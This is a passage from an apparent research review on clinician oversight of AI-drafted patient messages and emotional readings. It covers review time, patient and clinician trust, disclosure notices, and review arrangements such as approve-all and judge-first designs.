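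*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues that compared the time physicians spent on different kinds of changes. Changes to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but changes to scheduling took the most time in total because physicians made them so often. A hospital considering overrides would similarly need to know how often clinicians make them as well as how long each one takes, since a five-second correction made forty times a day takes more time in total than a one-minute correction made twice.

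### How long the patient waits

The largest study of drafts measured turnaround, the time between a patient's message and the first reply. Turnaround includes the hours a message sits unopened, so it can change a great deal while the clinician's working time stays the same.

*AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) covers 983,154 first replies sent by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center between March 2023 and May 2025. In December 2024, the hospital introduced a drafting tool from Epic, which makes patient-record software. The paper reports that turnaround then rose by 8.6% overall, but was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft.

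These two results explain why news accounts of the study seem to conflict. The headline *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) refers to replies that used a draft. Yesil's warning that the tool can slow communication refers to all replies sent after the tool was introduced.

Both can be true if most replies didn't use a draft. If clinicians used one for a fifth of their replies, as in New York, the other four-fifths would have had to become roughly 15% to 18% slower for turnaround to rise by 8.6% overall. Clinicians may have lost time looking at drafts they didn't want, or answered the messages with good drafts first and left the harder ones for later. The number of messages may also have kept growing, which would have slowed replies with or without the tool. The study wasn't randomised, so we can't tell how much each of these contributed.

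A quicker answer benefits a frightened patient even if it saves the clinician no work. But a hospital that introduced overrides could not tell whether they saved time overall just from seeing faster replies to the messages where clinicians used them.

### Work after hours

With drafts, the share of replies that Columbia's clinicians sent after hours changed by 0.61 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

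That small average combines two larger changes in opposite directions. When patients asked about test results during the day, using a draft lowered the share of after-hours replies by 3.67 percentage points, probably because clinicians could finish before going home. When patients wrote outside working hours, using a draft raised it by 4.52 points. Yesil suggests that a draft makes it easier for a doctor to answer from home. The after-hours results also depended on how the researchers defined working hours.

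Counting replies may miss much of the burden, because a reply that requires reading through a patient's record counts the same as a one-line refill approval. In *Barriers and Enablers to Asynchronous Secure Messaging Use*, a study of Ontario specialty clinics that didn't involve AI drafts, rheumatologists talked a lot about working late, yet only 7% of their department's replies went out after hours. One rheumatologist described having to look up the patient's record, the last follow-up note and the blood tests before answering: "it's like I'm doing a medical assessment at the end of the day."

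### How heavy the work feels

Clinicians often feel better about their inboxes when they have AI-drafted replies, even when the drafts don't save time. In a five-week pilot at Stanford in 2023, 162 clinicians had access to drafts, and their reading and writing times didn't change. But Physician's Weekly reports that among the 73 who completed surveys before and after, average scores fell from 61.31 to 47.26 for task load and from 1.95 to 1.62 for work exhaustion.

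The pilot had no comparison group, and clinicians who disliked the drafts may have skipped the second survey. The relief could still be real, because starting from a rough draft may be less tiring than starting from a blank page, even if it takes just as long. Clinicians in another trial covered by the systematic review seem to have made this distinction, since 72% thought drafts could reduce their mental effort but only 41% thought drafts could reduce their time in the inbox.

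Emotional readings might not bring the same relief as drafts, because they give the clinician something else to judge rather than something to send. Guo and colleagues note that emotionally difficult messages already cause stress for clinicians. Some clinicians might welcome help in seeing what a patient is worried about, while others might find it draining to check ratings of fear and guilt fifty times a day. Measuring review time would not capture either reaction.

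### An estimate for emotional readings

No timings of the task itself are available, so the figures here are only a rough illustration. If a clinician receives 50 messages a day and spends 20 seconds checking the emotional reading for each, the checks take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the clinician overrides ten of the readings and spends 30 seconds rereading each new draft, that adds 5 minutes, for a total of about 22.

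Twenty seconds allows for a careful check. The San Diego physicians' median time for reading a message was between 21 and 32 seconds, and a clinician who has just read the message might need only five seconds to look over seven ratings. The next table shows how the length of the check affects the total. Its last column divides the total by the ten overrides, which gives the editing time each override would have to save to make up for the time spent on review.

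| Time per check | 50 checks | 10 rereadings | Total | Saving needed per override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 4 min | 5 min | 9 min | 55 s |
| 20 s | 17 min | 5 min | 22 min | 130 s |
| 30 s | 25 min | 5 min | 30 min | 180 s |

Overrides are unlikely to save as much time as the last column requires. In San Diego, the median time to write and send an entire reply was about a minute, and only about a quarter of replies took two minutes or more, so an override can't normally save 130 seconds of editing. Even with five-second checks, it would have to save almost all of the writing time. On these assumptions, checking every reading takes more time than it saves, and a hospital would need some other reason to do it, such as safety. Checking only some of the messages would take less time.

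The estimate also leaves out the time it takes to change the ratings and wait for a new draft. In January 2024, drafts in the San Diego system appeared an average of 55 seconds after the patient's message arrived. This hardly mattered, because the physician usually hadn't opened the message yet. After an override, though, the clinician is at the screen waiting for the new draft. Ten waits of 55 seconds would add about 9 minutes. Newer systems may be much faster. The clinician could also move on to another message while waiting, but would then have to come back and remember what the first patient had said.

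### Live chat

In a live chat, the patient waits during every check. The clinician can't save the checks for one sitting, as they could with portal messages, because the patient's next message depends on the last reply.

Suppose the clinician takes 20 seconds to check each reading and 30 seconds to read each draft. A chat with 20 replies would then include almost 17 minutes of waiting, even if the clinician never changed anything. Each override would add the time needed to generate a new draft and read it.

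The checks would also make the clinician's day harder. Therabot's users sent a message roughly every minute and a half. With a 50-second check before each reply, one exchange would take about 140 seconds, leaving the clinician idle for 90 of them, which is too short for much other work. The clinician could supervise a second chat in those gaps, but both patients would sometimes need a reply at once, and one would have to wait longer. With three chats, the checks would take 150 seconds per round, more than the 140 available, so the clinician would have no breaks and would always be slightly behind.

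Nobody seems to have timed this kind of review. A hospital could shorten the checks by showing clinicians only the emotional reading and sending the reply unread, but then nobody would check the medical advice.

### Could an override save editing later?

A wrong emotional reading can affect much more than one sentence of a reply. If RECAP missed the patient's worry about the sons, the nurse might have to rewrite most of the draft, whereas a single override of the reading might fix all of those problems. If the system also saved the correction, the nurse might have less to fix in next month's reply.

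However, most faults in AI drafts don't seem to involve emotion. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, researchers examined AI replies to primary care messages. Among the 139 replies on general rather than clerical matters, they found faults in how 10 (7%) responded to emotion, how 56 (40%) delivered information, and how 52 (37%) gathered it.

The Dartmouth results also suggest that the main faults in AI drafts are medical. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with 2% for models without special training or instructions. In one case Dartmouth describes, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Correcting the AI's reading of her emotions, for example from "anxiety: likely"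 to "fear: very likely", would not have added that question to the draft.

The 7% may still understate how much an override has to fix. Seegmiller and colleagues' specially trained models almost always included some empathy where it belonged (a score of 0.99 out of 1), but their drafts contained only about 30% of what the clinicians had said in their own empathetic sentences. The drafts often expressed empathy about different things than the clinicians did, though some of that difference is surely a matter of taste.

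To save time, an override also has to be faster than editing the draft by hand. The nurse could delete the draft's first sentence and type "It must be hard when your sons ask if you're okay" in perhaps 15 seconds, without needing to reread the rest. An override may change every sentence, so the nurse would have to read the whole draft again. Overrides are therefore most likely to save time when the mistake runs through a long draft, or when the system would otherwise repeat it in later replies.

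To find out, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to one of three versions of the same system. The first would show only the draft reply, the second would also show the system's reading of the patient's emotions, and the third would let clinicians correct that reading. The second version matters because seeing the reading might help clinicians edit faster even if they can't correct it.

The researchers would have to log the time spent reading the message, checking the ratings, waiting for new drafts, rereading and editing. They should count every message a clinician opens, including those that get no reply, or they could repeat the confusion over the Columbia results. They should also follow each patient for several weeks, because a correction may help only in a later reply and a reply that misses the point may lead the patient to write again the next day. They would have to survey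 clinicians about how tiring they find the work.

Such a study would need many more clinicians than the 52 in San Diego, because an override is likely to change the average time by only seconds. It would also need to measure how many errors reach patients, because a clinician who trusts the system can save a lot of time by not checking it. Most physicians in the experiment with four faulty drafts thought the drafts were safe.

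## Does review increase trust?

Clinician review before a system replies could raise trust without making the system more reliable. If a hospital tells patients that a nurse checks every reply, some will trust the replies more, even if the nurse catches few mistakes. Clinicians can also misplace their trust, like the physicians who thought AI drafts were safe and missed most of the errors in them. It is therefore important to distinguish the trust people report from the trust a system's performance justifies.

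In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, survey participants rated their satisfaction with AI answers to patients' questions, and clinicians rated the answers' quality and empathy. Participants were most satisfied with the answers about cardiology, but clinicians rated those about endocrinology highest.

Nobody seems to have measured whether having a clinician check an AI system's reading of a patient's emotions changes anyone's trust. The evidence on patients is indirect and comes mostly from people who read a message and imagined being the patient. The evidence on clinicians comes from surveys, workshops and one small study of a screen that displayed patients' emotions.

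### Ratings from people who don't know the source

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* pooled 13 studies comparing the empathy of ChatGPT's replies with that of health professionals' replies. ChatGPT scored higher by 0.87 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which means its reply would seem more empathetic than a professional's about 73% of the time. The results varied widely between studies, and the two dermatology studies in the wider review favoured the human doctors.

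The review doesn't show that patients would trust a chatbot more than their own nurse. The raters hadn't asked the questions themselves, and in nearly all of the studies they didn't know which replies came from AI. The professionals were answering their own patients, with access to the records, in only two of the 15 studies. Length probably also helped ChatGPT, since two studies found that its shorter replies seemed less empathetic.

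According to the review, the advantage may shrink once people know the source. In an experiment it cites, people in online emotional-support chats rated AI-assisted replies as more empathetic until they learned that AI had been involved.

### When only the label changes

Researchers can isolate the effect of knowing the source by giving everyone the same text and changing only the stated author. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) describes two such experiments, one with 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities and one with 1,230 people representative of the UK population. Participants read four short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. One group believed that a physician had written the advice, another that an AI system had, and a third that the two had produced it together.

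In the first experiment, advice labeled "human" scored slightly higher than advice labeled "AI", by 0.27 standard deviations for empathy and 0.28 for reliability. The conversion that gives 73% for the meta-analysis gives about 58% for a difference of 0.27, where 50% would mean no difference. The label didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow advice if they thought AI had been involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

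*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey at Duke University's health system that varied whether AI or a human wrote a reply and which author, if any, the label named. The 1,455 respondents, nearly all current or former Duke patients, read replies to invented portal messages about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. On a five-point scale, they were 0.30 points more satisfied with AI-written replies than with human-written ones, whatever the label said. They also felt more cared for, by 0.43 points. Naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a human, and by 0.09 compared with naming no author.

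The text therefore mattered more than the label. If the two effects add up, an AI reply labeled as AI would still score about 0.17 points higher than a human reply labeled as human. The label had much the same effect for a refill as for a possible cancer. But the respondents belonged to a volunteer panel and were older and better educated than the members who didn't answer, and none was waiting for news about a scan.

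*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) found the same pattern in a newer experiment with 1,454 people. Each participant read a real question from an online forum and one answer, written by either ChatGPT or a physician. The researchers told participants who had written the answer, but in about half of the cases this was false. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

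| Who wrote the answer | Who participants thought wrote it | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |

People rated ChatGPT's answers highest when they thought a physician had written them. This is uncomfortable for hospitals, because the arrangement they would expect patients to like best would deceive those patients. However, people also rated ChatGPT's answers above the physicians' when both were labeled correctly. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers, and their answers seemed much more hurried, so a nurse who knows the patient might do better.

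Experiments on emotional support outside medicine have mostly found that people rate replies lower when they think an AI wrote them. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarises nine studies in which 6,282 participants found identical AI replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which people felt equally heard after AI and human replies when both were accurately labelled.

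Not disclosing the use of AI doesn't fully avoid the problem, because patients may suspect it anyway. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* cites an experiment in which people found replies presented as human less empathetic the more they believed AI had edited them. The paper also reports that people given a choice preferred human empathy, even though they rated the AI's higher.

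### Does it help to say that a clinician checked the reply?

In experiments by Reis and colleagues, crediting a physician alongside AI did not increase trust in the advice. People rated advice labeled as coming from both no higher than advice labeled as coming from AI alone, and they rated both below advice labeled as coming from a physician. Only the joint label was accurate, since ChatGPT had drafted all the advice and a physician had edited it and checked its accuracy.

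The wording may have been part of the problem. In the second experiment, the joint label described an AI-supported chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor reviewed and could revise. This emphasized the chatbot over an unnamed doctor, whereas a reply in a patient portal comes from a nurse or doctor whom the patient may know.

UC San Diego Health does name the clinician. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* quotes its notice: "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name. Cavalier and colleagues also asked patients to rank five possible notices. The most popular, ranked first by 33%, said that "Dr. T." had written the message "with the support of automated tools". But the researchers didn't test whether any of the notices made patients trust a message more.

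In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026), 340 American patients repeatedly chose between two versions of an information label for an imaginary smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. Adding a statement that the patient's healthcare provider verifies the results increased the likelihood that people would trust the device by 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.6 to 18.4). The effect was larger among people aged 55 or over (23.4 points) and among people who knew less about AI (19.3 points).

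These results don't necessarily contradict those of Reis and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues compared AI with and without a clinician's oversight, but didn't test a clinician working alone. Their participants also saw labels both with and without the statement, which would have drawn attention to it, while each participant in the other experiments saw only one kind of label. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about documents for clinical research, patients' trust was lowest for AI working alone and highest for people working without AI. Review may therefore recover some, but probably not all, of the trust that patients lose when they learn that AI was used.

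People also lose some trust in a clinician who uses AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician whose description either mentioned AI use or didn't. The average trustworthiness score was 3.88 when the description didn't mention AI, 3.66 when the physician used AI for administration, and 3.61 when the physician used it for treatment. Participants also rated the physicians who used AI as less competent and less empathetic, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. A nurse who signs an AI draft may make it more credible but lose some of their own credibility.

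The order of the work may also matter. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, had 489 people in Germany imagine four visits to an eye clinic. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 when AI only highlighted features in the images, and 5.00 when AI also suggested a diagnosis.

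A second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. When the doctor saw it alongside the images, trust was 0.64 points lower if the AI suggested a diagnosis than if it highlighted features. The difference shrank to about 0.18 and was no longer significant when the doctor made an independent assessment first. Many participants had worried that doctors would rely too much on the AI, and one wanted the doctor to decide first and "not be primed by the AI's suggestion".

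The participants were mostly in their twenties, and eye disease is very different from guilt, so the result may not apply here. But a rating such as "guilt: likely" resembles a suggested diagnosis more than a highlighted feature. Patients might mind less if the system only marked the sentence about the sons and left the nurse to interpret it.

### Reassurance without reliability

When Zhu and colleagues changed the device's accuracy from low to high, trust rose by 16.6 percentage points. Saying that a provider verifies the results raised trust by almost as much, 15.5 points, although the statement gave no information about how many errors the provider catches. Saying that the developers look for faults proactively, instead of waiting for problems, had no measurable effect on trust.

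A hospital could therefore gain trust with a review that does little. Review can even make emotional readings slightly less accurate, if reviewers miss most errors and change some correct readings to wrong ones. Telling patients about the review might still raise their trust considerably, and none of that increase would be justified.

Reported trust may also be a poor guide to behavior. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a non-medical experiment, 2,610 people received advice from an AI system that tended to agree with them too readily. Warnings about this slightly lowered their reported trust but had limited effect on how much the advice influenced them. A notice saying only that they were dealing with AI had no detectable effect even on their opinions of it.

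The second experiment by Reis and colleagues showed a similar mismatch. People said they were less willing to follow advice that involved AI, but when they could save a link to the service, 22.9% of the joint group saved it, compared with 19.3% of the physician group and 18.5% of the AI group. These differences could easily be due to chance, and saving a link is a much smaller commitment than following medical advice.

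Patients have few ways to judge whether a reply deserves trust. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that people believed advice more if it came from a nurse than from AI, but that it mattered more whether the advice fitted their expectations, especially when the risk was high. A patient who expects to hear that vomiting is normal during chemotherapy may trust a draft that says so and doubt a nurse who tells them to come in tonight.

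Researchers would need to compare people's trust in the system's readings with its actual errors to find out whether that trust is justified. Patients and clinicians should trust correct readings more than wrong ones. If review raises their trust in both equally, they become more confident but no better at telling which readings to believe.

### What people say about oversight

Patients often say they want a person to supervise medical AI. In *Perceptions and insights* (Knyahnytskyi, Eadie and colleagues, 2025), 45 psychiatric outpatients in Kingston, Ontario, answered open-ended survey questions about an AI system that had helped decide how urgently they needed care. They liked getting help sooner, and one reported finally receiving the right help and medication after 37 years. But several stressed the need for human oversight, and one worried that AI "can miss that 'gut' feeling".

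These patients already had the oversight they wanted, because a psychiatrist reviewed and confirmed every recommendation before anyone acted on it. One still wrote that "the AI diagnosed me with depression when my real problem is ADHD". The system wasn't supposed to diagnose anyone, and Knyahnytskyi and colleagues report that some patients misunderstood its role. The survey can't show whether the psychiatrist missed a mistake, the patient misread the result, or the patient was wrong about the ADHD. But the psychiatrist's approval didn't give this patient confidence in the outcome.

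*Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (Alves, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025) reports on online workshops with 11 people who have Parkinson's disease and, separately, six doctors. One patient said, "It's always good to know that someone is supervising the decision", and thought that many people would be frightened if a machine alone decided about their health. This patient valued supervision partly because it meant not "being treated only by a machine". A nurse who reads the message about the sons could meet that need without correcting any ratings.

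The doctors were more concerned with responsibility. One compared AI to a scanner, saying "You would never blame the CT machine" but you would hold the doctor responsible for interpreting the scan. Another said doctors could use AI to double-check things but shouldn't follow it blindly if something seems off. That works only if they notice the AI's mistakes, and in the experiments with planted errors they often missed them.

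The comments from Kingston and the workshops are good evidence of what people value, though both groups were small and the workshops favoured people who already knew something about AI. But people wanting oversight is not evidence that it works, and these comments can't show how many errors a reviewer would catch.

### Does visible reasoning win clinicians over?

Srinivasan and colleagues present RECAP on the premise that clinicians are more likely to trust and adopt a system if they can see its reasoning. They cite earlier research for this, but their own evaluations, which covered only finished replies, didn't test it.

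In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute-care staff, 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its output increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. One nurse practitioner said that with a supportive tool "you should be able to override the tool's recommendation". A nurse put their trust in AI at 50% and still worked through the reasoning independently.

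The 79% and 47% figures are answers to different questions, so the gap between them doesn't justify the paper's inference that clinicians' trust depends on transparency. Clinicians could sincerely agree with both statements and then use an explained system no more than an unexplained one. A proper test would give only some clinicians the explanation, then compare how often each group uses the system and accepts its mistakes.

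The closest study to RECAP's proposal is *Visualising Emotion in Support of Patient-Physician Communication* (Ma, Sun and colleagues), which tried the EMVIS system in face-to-face medical conversations. Software estimated seven states, including sadness, fear and a neutral mood, from video of the patient's face. The clinician's laptop showed them as bars that changed every two seconds, and the patient saw the same display on a tablet. After the conversation, a graph showed how the patient's emotions had shifted. The study involved 31 patients and 37 healthcare providers.

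Patients and providers were both mildly positive about using EMVIS. Each group's median answer was 3 (slightly likely) on a scale from 1 (extremely likely) to 7 (extremely unlikely). Nurses found it the most useful, with a median of 2, compared with 2.75 for physicians specialising in psychology and about 3.6 for campus doctors. There were only four campus doctors, and one of their complaints was that the screen came between them and patients they didn't know well.

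Patients and clinicians wanted different things from the display. Patients cared about the doctor's attitude and attention, and many felt that doctors took their emotions more seriously with EMVIS. Afterwards, they had little interest in the graph, which they thought was mainly for the clinicians. Less experienced physicians wanted help recognising emotions such as anger and fear, while senior ones wanted to track how treatment was going. Some senior physicians also asked for a second camera pointed at themselves, to see how patients affected their feelings.

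The senior psychologists also doubted the system's accuracy. When the bars didn't match their own impression of the patient, or appeared late, they worried about the time and attention it would take to work out what to do next. Showing an emotional reading can therefore lower trust as well as raise it. Lower trust may be a good thing, since a clinician who sees a wrong reading should trust it less. But Ma and colleagues didn't check whether the display or the psychologists were right.

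EMVIS is only a partial test of RECAP's premise, because it displayed estimates without the reasons for them and the study had no comparison group without the display. RECAP would also show its summary of the patient's situation and the factors behind the ratings. Seeing these could make clinicians more willing to use RECAP, but their trust might not be justified, since the model may not follow the ratings they approve.

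Clinicians' trust also depends on who they believe wrote the advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians did about as well as chance at telling AI-generated psychological advice from experts' advice, yet they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. A nurse might similarly trust a reading of a patient's emotions more if it seemed to come from a colleague.

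### Should patients know that a system is estimating their emotions?

Patients seem to assume that a person wrote the messages they receive unless they are told otherwise. In the Duke experiment, replies with no stated author did about as well as replies labeled as human. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, even if knowing makes them slightly less satisfied. They add that clinicians already have more power than patients, and that hiding relevant facts would increase the imbalance. Even leaving aside any legal duty to disclose, these reasons seem to outweigh a 0.13-point drop in satisfaction.

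A standard notice about automated drafting wouldn't tell patients about the emotional reading. "With the support of automated tools" could mean a spell-checker, and few patients would guess that software had rated how guilty they feel. But Cavalier and colleagues cite a bioethicist's concern that a bare disclosure means little to patients, while a technical explanation may overwhelm them. A hospital could use a short, specific notice, such as "Software estimated how you might be feeling and drafted this reply. Nurse Lee read your message and checked the reply before sending it." The notice would have to be true each time, and UC San Diego's wording would be wrong whenever a physician approved a draft unchanged.

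It isn't known whether patients would accept this. The 31 patients who tried EMVIS generally accepted it, but they had agreed to take part, and 20 were under 30. Twenty-three had a psychological illness and may have expected a doctor to study their emotions. Some patients disliked being filmed, which wouldn't apply to written messages. Others feared that the doctor would watch the display instead of listening to them. Some thought that seeing their own emotions on a screen wouldn't help while they were distressed, which is a reason not to send the ratings to every patient automatically.

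Patients may object more when a system infers something about them than when it repeats what they said. The chemotherapy patient told the care team about being scared but never mentioned guilt. One doctor in the Parkinson's workshops thought it "could be very dangerous" for AI to combine data and make connections that the patient had never disclosed.

Patients may also care what else the clinic does with the reading. Campus doctors in the EMVIS study found that the system gave them some hints, though not enough, about whether students were lying to get sick leave. A patient who would welcome a kinder reply might reasonably refuse to have the same software judge their honesty. A hospital that asks patients to accept emotional readings should therefore tell them what the readings are for, who can see them and how long they stay in the record.

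## How should review be arranged?

Clinician review of an AI system's work can mean very different things. The clinician might check and approve all of the system's work, form an opinion before seeing the AI's, look only at selected messages, or write the reply and let the system adjust its tone. The system could also check its emotional reading with the patient. No study seems to have compared these arrangements for emotional readings, so the evidence is indirect and comes from studies of diagnosis, crisis messages, peer support and a task about food.

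| Arrangement | What the clinician does | Where it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Checks every reading and draft before the patient gets a reply | The clinician stops looking closely, or makes good output worse |
| Judge first | Records an impression, then sees the AI's reading | It takes longer, and the impression may be wrong |
| Review selected cases | Checks only the messages that software flags | Errors in unflagged messages reach the patient |
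| Write first | Writes the reply and approves the AI's changes to its tone | If the clinician misses an emotion, the reply may miss it too |
| Ask the patient | Steps in only if the answer raises a concern | The patient may play down the problem or agree out of politeness |

### A chatbot with no check before it replies

Some systems reply to patients without anyone reviewing the reply first. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that explains test results at UC San Diego Health. In the summer of 2025, 131 adults tried it on their own results in a test copy of the portal, then answered a survey. Engineers and quality managers had tested the chatbot's instructions beforehand, including a rule never to invent results. The research team did some initial accuracy checks, but otherwise nobody logged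 the replies or reviewed them systematically.

Patients gave the chatbot 81 out of 100 for usability, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. But without a log, nobody can tell how many of its replies were wrong. One patient, whose report listed several polyps in the colon, asked, "How much should I be worried about these polyps?" A good answer needed to say that the tissue was benign but that one polyp was large enough to need further surveillance. A system that classified the patient as very frightened might stress the benign result and play down the need for surveillance without any clinician seeing it.

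The chatbot's maker, Epic, has since moved to automated testing. It runs thousands of simulated conversations with AI-generated patients, an AI program grades the replies, and people occasionally audit the grades. This checks the system in general but not the reply to any particular patient. It may be enough for explaining a cholesterol result, but it is a weaker safeguard for emotional readings because simulated patients are unlikely to cover everything real patients feel.

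Rizzo, Mozgai and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Expert Consensus Best Practices for the Safe, Ethical, and Effective Design* that qualified professionals supervise health chatbots and that a person be able to step in during a crisis. They describe these recommendations as expert opinion, not a tested standard.

### Approving everything

The fullest test of compulsory approval used guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of the Google system that took patients' histories at the Boston clinic. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, designed it to interview patients by text chat but leave all individual medical advice to a physician. They define such advice as any diagnosis specific to the patient and any recommendation of treatment, tests or other steps. Because the physician handles the advice afterwards, nobody has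 to watch the chat live.

g-AMIE first asks broad questions, then narrower ones to choose between possible diagnoses. A separate part of the software checks each reply for medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the reply if necessary. At the end of the chat, g-AMIE summarises what the patient has reported, asks whether the summary is right, and explains that a physician will see the conversation. It then writes a clinical note with the patient's account, any findings, a list of possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message telling the patient what it has concluded.

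The physician sees a single screen with the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message to the patient on the right. The team designed the screen with the help of 10 outpatient physicians. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases with actors as patients. Each actor went through the same case with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and other physicians graded the results. An AI program scored the diagnoses.

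| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 7% | 20% | 17% |

g-AMIE did well, but the review added little to its diagnoses. The physicians' edits improved its list of possible diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. This may be partly because, as Vedadi and colleagues point out, good work has more room to get worse than to get better. The result would also be expected from the accuracy formula, since a reviewer has fewer errors to fix as the AI improves.

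The review did help in other ways, as physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up and improved its plans for follow-up. The physicians and the graders may also have wanted different things from a note. In 43% of cases, the graders thought the physicians hadn't edited the patient's message appropriately, although the physicians had often given clinical reasons for their edits. None of the physicians had trained for this kind of review.

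Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. The figure for full consultations comes from an earlier study, so the saving is approximate. The physicians found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long. In interviews, some said they wanted to contact the patient directly instead of choosing between sending the message and booking a follow-up.

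g-AMIE's safeguard covers medical advice but not comments on feelings, which leaves a large gap for emotional readings. When one actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE declined to discuss possible diagnoses but said "it's natural to be worried". That is a mild emotional reading, and the actor received it before any physician had seen it. The actors rated g-AMIE above the human interviewers for showing empathy, but they were only playing patients, so we can't tell from their ratings how a frightened person would have taken the comment.

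A hospital could extend the rule so that the system offers only general acknowledgement during the chat, such as "That sounds hard", and leaves any specific interpretation, such as "You seem to feel guilty about your sons", for the message that the physician approves. The physician's screen could show the emotional reading beside the transcript, with the patient's own words marked, so that the physician could check it without rereading the whole conversation.

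Live approval is harder to organise. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit the reply or take over the conversation, but the patient may already have read the reply by then. The service can also handle only as many conversations as its doctors have time to supervise.

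### Judging first

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer straight away may never form an independent opinion. Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept a suggestion, for instance by hiding it until they have given their own answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some participants saw each suggestion and its explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

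| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing made people much better at rejecting the AI's bad suggestions, though they still did worse on those questions than people who had no AI. It barely changed their overall accuracy, so they must have done worse when the AI was right, by about 5 percentage points judging by these averages, probably because they rejected some good suggestions. A hospital that measured only how often clinicians caught the AI's mistakes would miss this drop.

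The experiment also gives only weak support for answering first specifically, because the three forcing designs didn't differ significantly. Participants found the forcing designs more complex to use than immediate suggestions, and those who liked and trusted the system most tended to perform worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which the designs that reduce overreliance the most are often the ones people find frustrating.

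Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's analysis has had mixed results in clinical tests. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw its analysis before giving their own scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The 3-point gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

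Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds when the researchers left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. Only the 92-second difference was statistically significant. Answering first didn't seem to make physicians much less willing to use the tool, since 95% of those who did so said they would use it in their daily work, compared with 96% of the others. All were volunteers, though, and may have liked AI to begin with.

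Judging first may still help against errors, despite these results. Everett and colleagues didn't deliberately include wrong advice, and GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the physicians it was helping, so following it was usually sensible. Whether clinicians judge before or after seeing the AI's answer should matter more when the AI is wrong more often.

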